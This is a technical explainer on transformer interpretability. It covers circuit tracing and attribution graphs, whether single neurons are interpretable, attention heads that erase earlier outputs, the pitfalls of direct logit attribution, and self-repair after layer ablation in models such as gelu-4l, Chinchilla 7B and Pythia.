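A mixed head has one term in the usual sum and two in this one, and those terms could be split further. Any vector $v$ equals $p + (v - p)$ for any $p$, and the attributions of the two parts still add up exactly to that of the whole. In the two-number example, the MLP wrote (−1, 1) because one neuron wrote (−1, 0) and another wrote (0, 1). But (5, 5) and (−6, −4) give the same total, and neither corresponds to anything in the model. We therefore need grounds other than exactness for deciding which parts are real units.

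The transformer architecture has some built-in units. Each head has its own attention pattern, and the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. But a head is a coarse unit. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small sent their signal through one or two directions out of 64, and in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) note that large components play many unrelated roles across different texts.

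Neurons are much smaller, but for years most researchers thought they could not be interpreted. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a model with more concepts than neurons has to spread each concept over several neurons.

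Learned features are an attempt to undo this. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. A transcoder does something similar for a whole MLP, predicting its output from its input using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. These methods often give features that people can name. They also add a training step, leave part of the original vector unexplained, and can produce nameable features even from networks with random weights. Being able to name a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model computes with it, and researchers have to test that by intervening.

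### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic built such features into a method for following a computation from the prompt to the output. Their cross-layer transcoder has features at every layer. Each feature reads the stream at its own layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$f_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x_\ell\big), \qquad \hat{m}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, f_k$$

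Here $f_\ell$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell$, $x_\ell$ is the stream they read, and $\hat{m}_\ell$ approximates the MLP output $m_\ell$. JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{m}_\ell - m_\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell,\, i} \tanh\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, f_{\ell,i}\big)$$

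The first term penalises errors. The second penalises active features, but because tanh levels off, strengthening an already strong feature adds little to the penalty. The constants $\lambda$ and $c$ set the balance. Letting a feature write to many layers keeps the result simpler, because when several consecutive MLPs reinforce the same concept, one feature can represent all their contributions.

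Substituting these reconstructions for every MLP gives a replacement model. In a small 18-layer transformer, the largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues call this remarkable, while Barez and colleagues cite it as a limitation. The test excluded tokens that the original model got wrong or predicted with at least 80% confidence, so the figure doesn't measure how often the two models agree on ordinary text. But it shows that errors build up over the layers enough to change many answers.

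To study one prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record everything.
2. Replace each MLP output with its reconstruction, and add an error vector equal to whatever the reconstruction missed.
3. Fix every attention pattern and every normalisation scale at its value in the original run.

The local model reproduces all the original activations and logits exactly. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. A vector written by one feature travels to another either straight along the residual stream or through the OV circuits of heads whose attention weights are now constants. Both routes are linear, so the input to a target feature $t$, before its threshold, is a plain sum over source features $s$, plus terms for the token embeddings and the error vectors:

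$$h_t = \sum_s f_s\, w_{s \to t} + \dots, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top\, J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, d_s^{\,\ell}$$

The vector $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what feature $s$ writes at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, $e_t$ holds the input weights of $t$, and $J_{\ell \to \ell_t}$ is the linear map that the residual connections and frozen heads apply between layers $\ell$ and $\ell_t$. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is a virtual weight like those in the two-layer model, extended to features and summed over every linear route. Freezing the attention patterns made that model linear too, but here the features also let the calculation continue past the MLPs, where path expansion had to stop.

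Each product $f_s\, w_{s \to t}$ becomes an arrow in an attribution graph, whose nodes are features, tokens, errors and output logits. Each arrow represents a direct effect, and chains of arrows represent indirect effects. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph to the nodes that most influence the output. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

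### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method, with 30 million features, to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a production model. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

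The researchers labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped related ones by hand. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both activate a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of "Austin". The graph contains shortcut reasoning alongside these two steps.

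This resembles the additive recall in Pythia, where one source supplied facts about the subject and another supplied answers of the right type, except that here a feature activates only if its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 2.5 and receives 2.0 from Texas features and 1.2 from "say a capital" (these numbers are also invented). Its input is 3.2, so it activates at 3.2. Without "say a capital", the input would be 2.0 and the feature wouldn't activate. Removing an arrow of 1.2 would therefore lower the activation by 3.2. The arrows add up exactly to the input, but they don't measure the effect of removing one of them.

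For that reason, and because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in Claude itself. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values:

| Group inhibited | Groups that weaken | Group largely unaffected | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas, "say Austin" | "Say a capital" | Capitals of other states |
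| Capital | "Say a capital", "say Austin" | Texas | |
| "Say a capital" | | | Words that are not capitals |

They then replaced the middle step. A second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, gave a graph of the same shape, with California features in place of the Texas ones. Inhibiting the Texas features and activating the California features on the original prompt made the model answer "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with places that are not US states, and some of those needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because such features fit less well into a circuit that normally handles states.

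These tests give good evidence that the model can use a Texas step on this prompt. They are weaker evidence of how much of the answer normally depends on that step, because setting a feature to a negative value does more than remove it, and the experimenter chooses how strong the intervention is.

*ADAG* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. It traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and steered each group of units in the graph separately. Steering on a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability, as if it had identified the state but not gone on to its capital. Steering on a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut "Austin" to 52.7%, while "Oklahoma" and "Atlanta", which begin the names of other state capitals, rose to 22.1% and 11.8%. But many groups had almost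 no influence on the output. For example, steering on "western state capitals" left "Austin" at 96.5%, even though the label sounds relevant.

Because the frozen heads still carry outputs from one position to another, an attribution graph can also credit features far from the prediction, which DLA can't do. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. The second line ended in "rabbit". The researchers traced that word back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active on the line break before the second line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the last word only when they intervened at the line break. They found such planning features in about half the poems they examined.

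### Errors and frozen attention

The error vectors make the local model exact, but the graph doesn't explain them. Error nodes have outgoing arrows and no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one ends there. The exact match isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error vectors guarantee it for any set of features. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. Two models that give the same output on one prompt may respond differently to an intervention, and researchers can only find this out by intervening.

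To change a cross-layer feature, Lindsey and colleagues choose an intervention layer and hold all activations before it at their altered values. Effects before that layer then automatically match the graph's direct effects, so this match is not evidence that the graph is correct. After that layer, the model's behavior can differ from the graph's predictions, either because mechanisms missing from the graph outweigh the predicted effect or because a predicted chain of steps doesn't exist in the real model. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

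They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that their published examples are the successes. Even in those, they believe they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team reports that over the past year it has moved from full decomposition towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. It gives practical reasons, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour in deployed models.

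Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why a head attended to a particular position. It shows only what the head moved from that position to another. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes the same limitation in graphs built from ordinary transcoders, where the direct effects are exact but don't include a feature's influence on attention patterns.

Attribution graphs can miss contributions that work by changing where attention heads attend. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The attribution graph had clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each leading to features for that word's first letter in the right position. In the graph, "National" had hardly any influence on the output. The researchers suspect that the word mattered mainly by helping heads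 find the other three. An attribution graph would also show little influence from the previous-token head in the induction circuit, because that head mainly changes where another head attends.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover this. As in the two-layer model, attention scores split into one term for each pair of parts, but here the parts are features, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. The method adds these interactions to the graph to explain attention patterns. Because of the softmax, each attention weight still depends on the scores at other positions, so a pair's term in the score isn't the same as its effect on the weight.

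### The case for neurons

Ameisen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the same method would work with plain neurons and still give useful insights. Neurons need no second model. They also need no error vectors, because their outputs add up to exactly what the MLP writes. Several studies from 2026 dispute the two supposed drawbacks of neurons, that nobody could interpret them and that too many took part in each computation.

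Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features, and built a circuit-tracing method on those neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread its evidence that neurons are unreadable.

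Part of the argument depends on the sign of a neuron's activation. In the gated MLPs of most recent models, the activation is

$$n_u = \text{SiLU}(g_u \cdot \tilde{x})\,(v_u \cdot \tilde{x})$$

The SiLU function is close to zero for strongly negative inputs, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor's sign determines whether the neuron writes its output vector or the opposite vector. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and examines them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

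These numbers depend on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. Including weak activations adds loosely related topics. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to voyages in general. An automated tool that used only the preceding text reported unrelated jobs for this neuron, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat". He explains most of the remaining mixtures by gradual growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

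The figures from 2023 were much lower. *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron in a small one-layer model an interpretability score of 0 out of 14. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the definition of a neuron's job have all changed since, so the gap between 1.7% and 90% doesn't measure how much more interpretable neurons have become.

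*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tested the readings by using them to predict neuron activity. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped its firings into modes according to those connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and from that description alone a second model could tell text that fires the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Substituting simulated activations for those of ablated neurons undid 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair, a figure that covers only strong activations.

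It is less settled whether a few strong neurons are enough. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found across 23 models that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger total number, to stay within the limit the paper set on lost accuracy.

Superposition would also remain in the residual stream even if each neuron had a clear meaning. GPT-2 small has 48 neurons for every dimension of its stream, so their output vectors must overlap heavily.

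In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) use the J-lens to read a neuron's output vector and study what the neuron adds to the stream. Most earlier work studied what makes a neuron fire. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about who wrote one of the Gospels. It adds "John" in both cases, though the topics look unrelated. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron's gate opens only when its activation is negative, so it writes the opposite of its output vector, and reading the vector with the wrong sign would also miss the name.

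In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't rule out neurons that add one concept at one pole and an unrelated one at the other. The lens also favours concepts that fit in a single token, so it may reveal little about neurons that handle grammar or bookkeeping.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. This suggests that the drift Belrose and colleagues measured comes at least partly from new directions rather than from old ones changing meaning.

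To make the model get a single fact wrong, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. Switching off just one would therefore make it look unimportant, even where its contribution is easy to read and supports the right answer.

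## A head whose output is erased two layers later

Elhage and colleagues had guessed that models delete old information to free up space in the stream. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found attention heads that seem to do this in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer from Neel Nanda's collection of toy models. They call the behaviour clean-up and describe it in four steps:

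1. An early component writes a vector to the stream.
2. Later components use that vector.
3. Another component erases it by writing its negative.
4. The freed direction carries something else, or the unembedding reads it.

Their experiments cover the writing and erasing of the vector. They leave the last step to future work and don't identify which components use the vector before it is erased.

### Measuring how much of a vector is left

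To follow a vector through the model, Dao and colleagues define the projection ratio

$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

Here $b$ is the output of the head under study, and $a$ is either the stream at some later point or the output of another component. $\text{PR}(a,b)\,b$ is the part of $a$ along $b$, and the rest of $a$ is perpendicular to $b$. A ratio of 1 means $a$ contains as much of $b$ as the head wrote, and 0 means $a$ contains nothing along that direction. If the ratio is negative, $a$ points partly opposite to $b$.

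The ratio includes everything in the stream along the head's output direction, whichever component wrote it. In the earlier example with two numbers, head 1 wrote (3, 0), and the stream after both heads was (4, 1). The ratio is 4/3 because the embedding had already written (1, 0) in the same direction. Like DLA, the ratio splits exactly by component, since the ratio for a sum of vectors is the sum of their ratios. The only difference is that the ratio projects onto the head's own output instead of a token's unembedding vector.

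Dao and colleagues scanned the whole model for outputs that later disappear and found one from head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2). They measured the median ratio over 300 random prompts from the training data, with 1,024 positions each. It was about 0 before the head wrote, rose to about 1 afterwards, and stayed there until the end of layer 1. It fell back to nearly 0 after the attention layer in layer 2.

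Six heads in that layer, L2H2 to L2H7, consistently cancelled part of L0H2's output. The median of their summed ratios was −0.903, so together they typically removed about nine tenths of it. The amount varied more across positions than across prompts. A ratio near zero doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a component could have moved it to another direction first.

### Testing whether the heads respond to L0H2

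Dao and colleagues tested whether the six heads respond to L0H2's output or write a fixed vector that happens to point away from it. They subtracted that output from the stream only where the layer-2 heads compute their values. The queries and keys stayed the same, every other component received the unaltered stream, and L0H2's output itself stayed in the sum. A fixed vector would still have cancelled it. Instead, the projection ratio remained high after layer 2, and most of the erasure by the individual heads stopped.

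The erasure is therefore a case of V-composition. L0H2's output goes through the OV circuits of the six heads and comes out roughly reversed. Copy suppression in GPT-2 small works differently, because the stream's current prediction determines where head 10.7 attends.

Normalisation should make such erasure difficult. The heads read a normalised copy of the stream, which hides its scale, but to cancel a vector they have to write its negative at full size. The post *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* argues this too, but reports that the stream's norm unexpectedly falls in some EleutherAI models. It suggests that a model can learn to predict the scale well enough to delete part of what it wrote earlier. The six heads in gelu-4l would need a similar ability.

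It is unclear why the model removes this vector. Dao and colleagues don't know what L0H2 does, though it resembles heads that supply information about a token's position. If early layers use that information and later ones don't, erasing it would make sense as memory management. But the experiments establish only that the erasure happens, not that it benefits the model.

### Four predictions with a misleading score

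Dao and colleagues then looked for cases in which DLA would wrongly credit L0H2. They hand-picked four tokens and, for each, wrote a prompt that made the model rank it first.

| Prompt | Top two predictions | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom", "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State", "University" | 1.89 |
| The start of a Python class, ending in "def" | "__", "get" | 3.02 |
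| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church", "church" | 0.94 |

L0H2 had a substantial DLA on all four prompts. Dao and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts of the same length, and its scores didn't change. When they did the same with the head that had the highest DLA on each prompt, the scores changed drastically. A head that raises "State" over "University" by the same amount in any text can't be responding to "Michigan". The researchers conclude that L0H2 doesn't contribute directly to these predictions.

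The replacement test alone wouldn't be enough to show this. If L0H2's output survived to the end, it would act as a constant bias towards "State" that would help the model after "Michigan". The projection ratio is stronger evidence because it shows that most of the output is gone after layer 2. The replacement test also measured only L0H2's own score, not how far the model's final preference moved. Because the researchers chose the prompts to expose the problem, we can't tell from these examples how often it occurs.

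To study more typical text, they took 30 samples from the training data and computed the logit difference between the model's top two predictions at every position, about 30,000 in all. The correlation between L0H2's DLA and the summed DLA of the six erasing heads was only −0.159. Someone reading a list of contributions would therefore be unlikely to notice that the six heads' scores partly cancel L0H2's.

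Dao and colleagues suspected that the other work these heads do was hiding the relationship. They isolated the part of each erasing head's output that comes from L0H2:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a^{e}_{ij}\, W_{OV}^{e}\, \tilde{h}_j$$

Here $\tilde{h}_j$ is L0H2's output at position $j$ after layer 2's normalisation, $a^e_{ij}$ are the erasing head's attention weights, and $W_{OV}^e$ is its OV matrix. For this part alone, the correlation with L0H2's score was −0.716. Perfect erasure would give a correlation of −1 and a slope of −1. Correlation measures only how consistently the two scores oppose each other, so heads that always removed exactly half of L0H2's contribution would also have a correlation of −1. The slope measures how much of the contribution they remove.

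### Why the scores are correct but misleading

Suppose L0H2's output adds 2.0 to a logit difference (the numbers here are invented). In response, the six heads write −0.9 times that output, which contributes −1.8. The rest of their output contributes +0.5, so their total DLA is −1.3. Together, L0H2 and the six heads add 0.7 to the logit difference.

Each score is misleading about the effect of removing a component. With everything else frozen, removing L0H2 would lower the logit difference by 2.0, as its DLA indicates, but the six frozen heads would still write −1.8 to cancel a vector that is no longer there. If they can respond, they stop writing the −1.8, and the logit difference falls by only 0.2. In the terms introduced earlier, the direct effect is −2.0, the indirect effect is +1.8, and the total effect is −0.2, ignoring any changes in other components and in the final scale.

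The six heads are just as easy to misread. With a DLA of −1.3, they seem to push against the right answer, but the rest of their output supports it. Most of the negative score comes from removing a vector that L0H2 writes in any text.

According to *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), the total effect can even have the opposite sign from the DLA. If the later heads wrote −1.2 times L0H2's output, L0H2's DLA would still be +2.0, but its total effect on the logit difference would be −0.4. The paper says such errors are likely to be worst for heads in early layers, which have more components after them. It suggests that a learned linear lens could in principle correct errors from later attention heads, but not those from the nonlinear MLPs.

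A high DLA for an early head therefore needs to be checked with patching. Replacing the head's input shows whether the score depends on the text, and patching its output measures the total effect. A small total effect can mean erasure, as with L0H2, or self-repair, as with the name movers in GPT-2 small. The projection ratio can distinguish the two because it needs no ablation.

### Erasure in larger models

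Ferrando and colleagues call the evidence from gelu-4l convincing, and it is, but only for one head in one small model. Dao and colleagues wanted to look for the same behaviour elsewhere and check whether earlier studies had misread the high DLA of some early heads. Later work has found erasure in much larger models, though mostly by comparing whole layers.

The closest parallel is massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates of the stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that one or two early layers write them and the residual stream carries them through the middle of the model. One or a few layers near the end then cancel them by writing values of the same size with the opposite sign. As in gelu-4l, a later component cancels what an earlier one wrote, but massive activations survive for most of the model's depth.

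In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used cosine similarity to compare what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B writes with the stream it adds to, on ten maths problems. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite vectors. After a few early layers, most of the first half of the model wrote against the stream. This changed abruptly around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already there. The measure can't show which component's output a layer is erasing. The researchers add that it misses new information written at the same time, and that overlapping features make it harder to interpret.

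Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of individual layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of each model. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The projection ratio equals the cosine similarity times the ratio of the two vectors' lengths. For outputs of equal length, a similarity of −0.2 therefore means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one wrote, far less than the nine tenths in gelu-4l.

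They also tested whether the second layer responds to the first by changing the first layer's output in the second layer's input. When they scaled that output up, the second layer wrote more strongly in the opposite direction, and the relationship was roughly linear. When they removed it, the second layer often wrote partly in the same direction as the missing output, which resembles self-repair.

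The second layer cancelled only part of the first layer's output. Patrawala and colleagues used derivatives to estimate how the second layer responds to a small change along each direction. Among the strongest directions in the first layer's output, many had a response near −1 (full erasure), while others had a response near +0.5 (reinforcement). They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For "202" at the end of "1,808,202", a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the DLA of a single layer would often include candidates that the next layer removes.

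In these models, MLPs seem to do most of the cancelling, while the outputs of different attention layers tend to agree. So cancellation may not typically involve six heads erasing another head's output. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent cancellation between neighbouring layers in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and suggest that dropout may be the reason. But averaging over whole layers can hide what single heads do, and comparing neighbouring layers would have missed L0H2, because its output survives layer 1 intact.

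*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates heads into "writers" and "cancellers" on tasks where the model has to infer a rule from examples. Cancellers have negative DLA for the right answer. Shuffling the values that one canceller, L11.H4, copied while keeping its attention weights fixed brought its score much closer to zero, so the score depends on the content the head reads. But when the task was to give a word's opposite, removing the same head lowered the right answer's logit. A negative score on one task therefore doesn't show that a head is an eraser. In gelu-4l, the evidence for erasure came from removing one particular head's output from what the later heads copied.

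## Removing attention layers from Chinchilla 7B

Erasure and self-repair can both occur in the same model, sometimes on the same prompt. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this when they removed single layers from a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model in the Chinchilla family. They had set out to automate ablation studies but ended up studying how the rest of the model responded to each ablation.

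The 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements that other researchers had built to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt stops just before the answer, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

### Two measures of importance

The researchers measured the importance of every attention layer and every MLP in two ways, always at the last position and for the token the model ranked first. The first measure was the layer's direct logit attribution. The second was the total effect of resample ablation, which is the drop in that token's logit, averaged over 15 replacement prompts. They subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary in both measures.

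In Chinchilla, the drop from removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers. The smaller drop is unexpected because removing a layer takes its own term out of the sum and may also remove something that later layers depend on.

The early layers had almost no direct effect on the top token's logit, but ablating them lowered it a lot because later layers depend on what they write. DLA therefore underrates early layers. Ablation underrates many of the layers after them, but at the very end of the model a layer has little effect besides its direct one, because few components are left to respond.

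### How the later layers respond

To find out why the drop was so small, McGrath and colleagues compared every later layer's DLA before and after the ablation. For attention layer $k$, they added up the changes:

$$C_k = \sum_{l > k} \big[\text{DLA}'(a_l) - \text{DLA}(a_l)\big] + \sum_{l \ge k} \big[\text{DLA}'(m_l) - \text{DLA}(m_l)\big]$$

The prime marks the run with the ablation. The second sum starts at layer $k$ itself because that layer's MLP comes after its attention.

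Two kinds of change made up most of this total. First, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the top token than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off, though they note that the model usually regains less than it lost. Second, several late MLPs that had been lowering the top token's logit now lowered it less.

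Suppose the ablated layer had contributed 2.0 to the logit (the numbers here are invented). After the ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.2, and the late MLPs' combined contribution rises from −1.5 to −0.8. Each change restores 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.6.

The researchers describe the MLPs' behaviour as erasure, but they measured only the effect on one token's logit, which is narrower evidence than that from gelu-4l. An MLP that pushes down whichever token is ahead, as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small, would produce the same numbers without writing the negative of the attention layer's output. In either case the MLP responds to the model's provisional answer, so its neurons may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text.

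Across all prompts, the compensation was most predictable at layer 23, where a straight-line fit to the ablated attention layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance. The slope of the line, not the variance explained, measures how much of the loss the model recovered. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The slope was below one at every layer past 13, so these ablations still did some harm. After early ablations, later attention layers did more of the compensating. By layer 22 the MLPs' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all the compensation came from MLPs that had stopped lowering the token's logit.

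Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from image networks with little harm, but their results left open whether those blocks did little or other blocks compensated for them. When attention layers in the middle of Chinchilla were removed, other layers clearly compensated. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important a component is, the more likely the model is to withstand its removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later found that self-repair also occurs when single heads are removed on ordinary text, in several model families, and that it is incomplete there too.

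### Two equations with the same total effect

A toy model with one input, $u$, reduces the two responses to their simplest form. The first component writes $x = u$, and a later component adds $f(x, u)$:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

McGrath and colleagues look for functions $f$ that leave $y$ unchanged when someone sets $x$ to zero, and give two:

$$f_{\text{erasure}} = -x, \qquad f_{\text{repair}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

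| | $x$ | $f$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | $u$ | $-u$ | 0 |
| Erasure, $x$ removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | $u$ | 0 | $u$ |
| Self-repair, $x$ removed | 0 | $u$ | $u$ |

The total effect is zero in both models. Under erasure, the output is zero whether or not the first component writes anything. Under self-repair, the output is $u$ either way, because the later component writes $u$ when the first doesn't. The direct effect is $-u$ and the indirect effect is $+u$ in both models, so these effects don't distinguish the models either. The models differ in what the later component writes during the intact run, which is $-u$ under erasure and nothing under self-repair.

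The self-repair equation also assumes that any change in $x$ turns the later component fully on. Full removal can't test this assumption, because the gradual function $f = u - x$ would give the same values in the two self-repair lines of the table. The two functions differ only for partial ablations. If $x$ falls to half of $u$, the original function gives $u$, and the gradual one gives $u/2$.

### A response without a switch

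Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran the partial version of this experiment. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted and had the opposite answer. In every model, one or two MLP neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the total effect on the answer. The researchers set such a neuron's activation to

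$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements and $\Delta$ is the partner's activation minus the original's. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the statements, and at −1 it has the partner's value. The researchers then measured how much each of 81 later directions, mostly single neurons or parts of heads, supported the right answer at each setting. Between −1 and 1, the results fit a straight line:

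$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ reliably differed from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, meaning those directions supported the answer more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to the values at $\lambda = 1$, 0 and −1 predicted those at ±½ with a median error of 9% of each direction's range, whereas a switch would have produced a jump.

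Ahmad and colleagues conclude that later components oppose the signal all the time, so self-repair is only the loss of that opposition after ablation, not a reaction to damage. They have good evidence that the response is gradual and follows a rule already in the weights. For instance, the alignment between the first neuron's output weights and a later direction's input weights predicted the rank order of the slopes fairly well (a correlation of 0.73). But erasure and self-repair are still different even if the response is linear. With $\gamma = -3$, a component with $\text{own} = 0$ contributes −3 in the intact model and 0 once the signal has gone, while a component with $\text{own} = 3$ contributes 0 and then 3. Only the first opposes the answer in the intact model.

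The study covers one task, and the researchers chose later directions whose output vectors promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The ratio of 52 to 16 is therefore weak evidence about components in general. The researchers also tested the name circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes.

By the formula, setting an activation to any value $v$ amounts to choosing $\lambda = 2(m - v)/\Delta$, which differs from one pair of statements to the next. Ablation studies that replace an activation with zero, or with its value on another prompt, therefore remove a different share of the signal each time and sometimes reverse it. This may partly explain why single replacements gave such variable results in Chinchilla.

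### Less repair in larger models

In a study of compression, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split repair into its sources with an exact equation. They removed the heads that copy the right name in the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", and wrote the resulting harm as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, $R$ is how much less the copy-suppression heads push against the name, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads caused 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from the other heads and MLPs.

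The balance changed with size in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. After removals that each took away 0.5 logits of direct contribution, the 410-million-parameter model recovered fully and ended up slightly above its normal score, while the 12-billion-parameter model ended up 0.38 logits below its normal score. One reason is that the larger model had less suppression to release. Its copy-suppression heads normally lowered the right name's lead by about 0.2 logits, compared with 1.1 in the smaller model.

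The 12B model still had working backup heads. When the researchers fixed the most responsive heads at their original outputs, the harm to the model grew by about 0.30 logits, although the net response of its remaining heads was only 0.07. Some heads may respond in opposite directions and partly cancel each other out, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

In a similar test, Pythia 6.9B recovered about a third of the loss, well below the 70% in Chinchilla's middle layers. The two experiments removed different things and used different tasks, so neither figure is a general rate of repair for models of this size.

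The same trend appeared when the researchers compressed the copying heads by rounding their weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The share of the heads' lost contribution that showed up as a loss in the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. A small model can therefore pass a benchmark after compression because other components compensate for the damaged heads, but a larger model may fail it.

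### Why a model would repair itself

Self-repair seems to waste parameters, since nobody ablates layers during ordinary use. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected as the cause, can't explain it in Chinchilla 7B, which was trained without any form of dropout, including variants that skip whole layers. Dropout could still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2.

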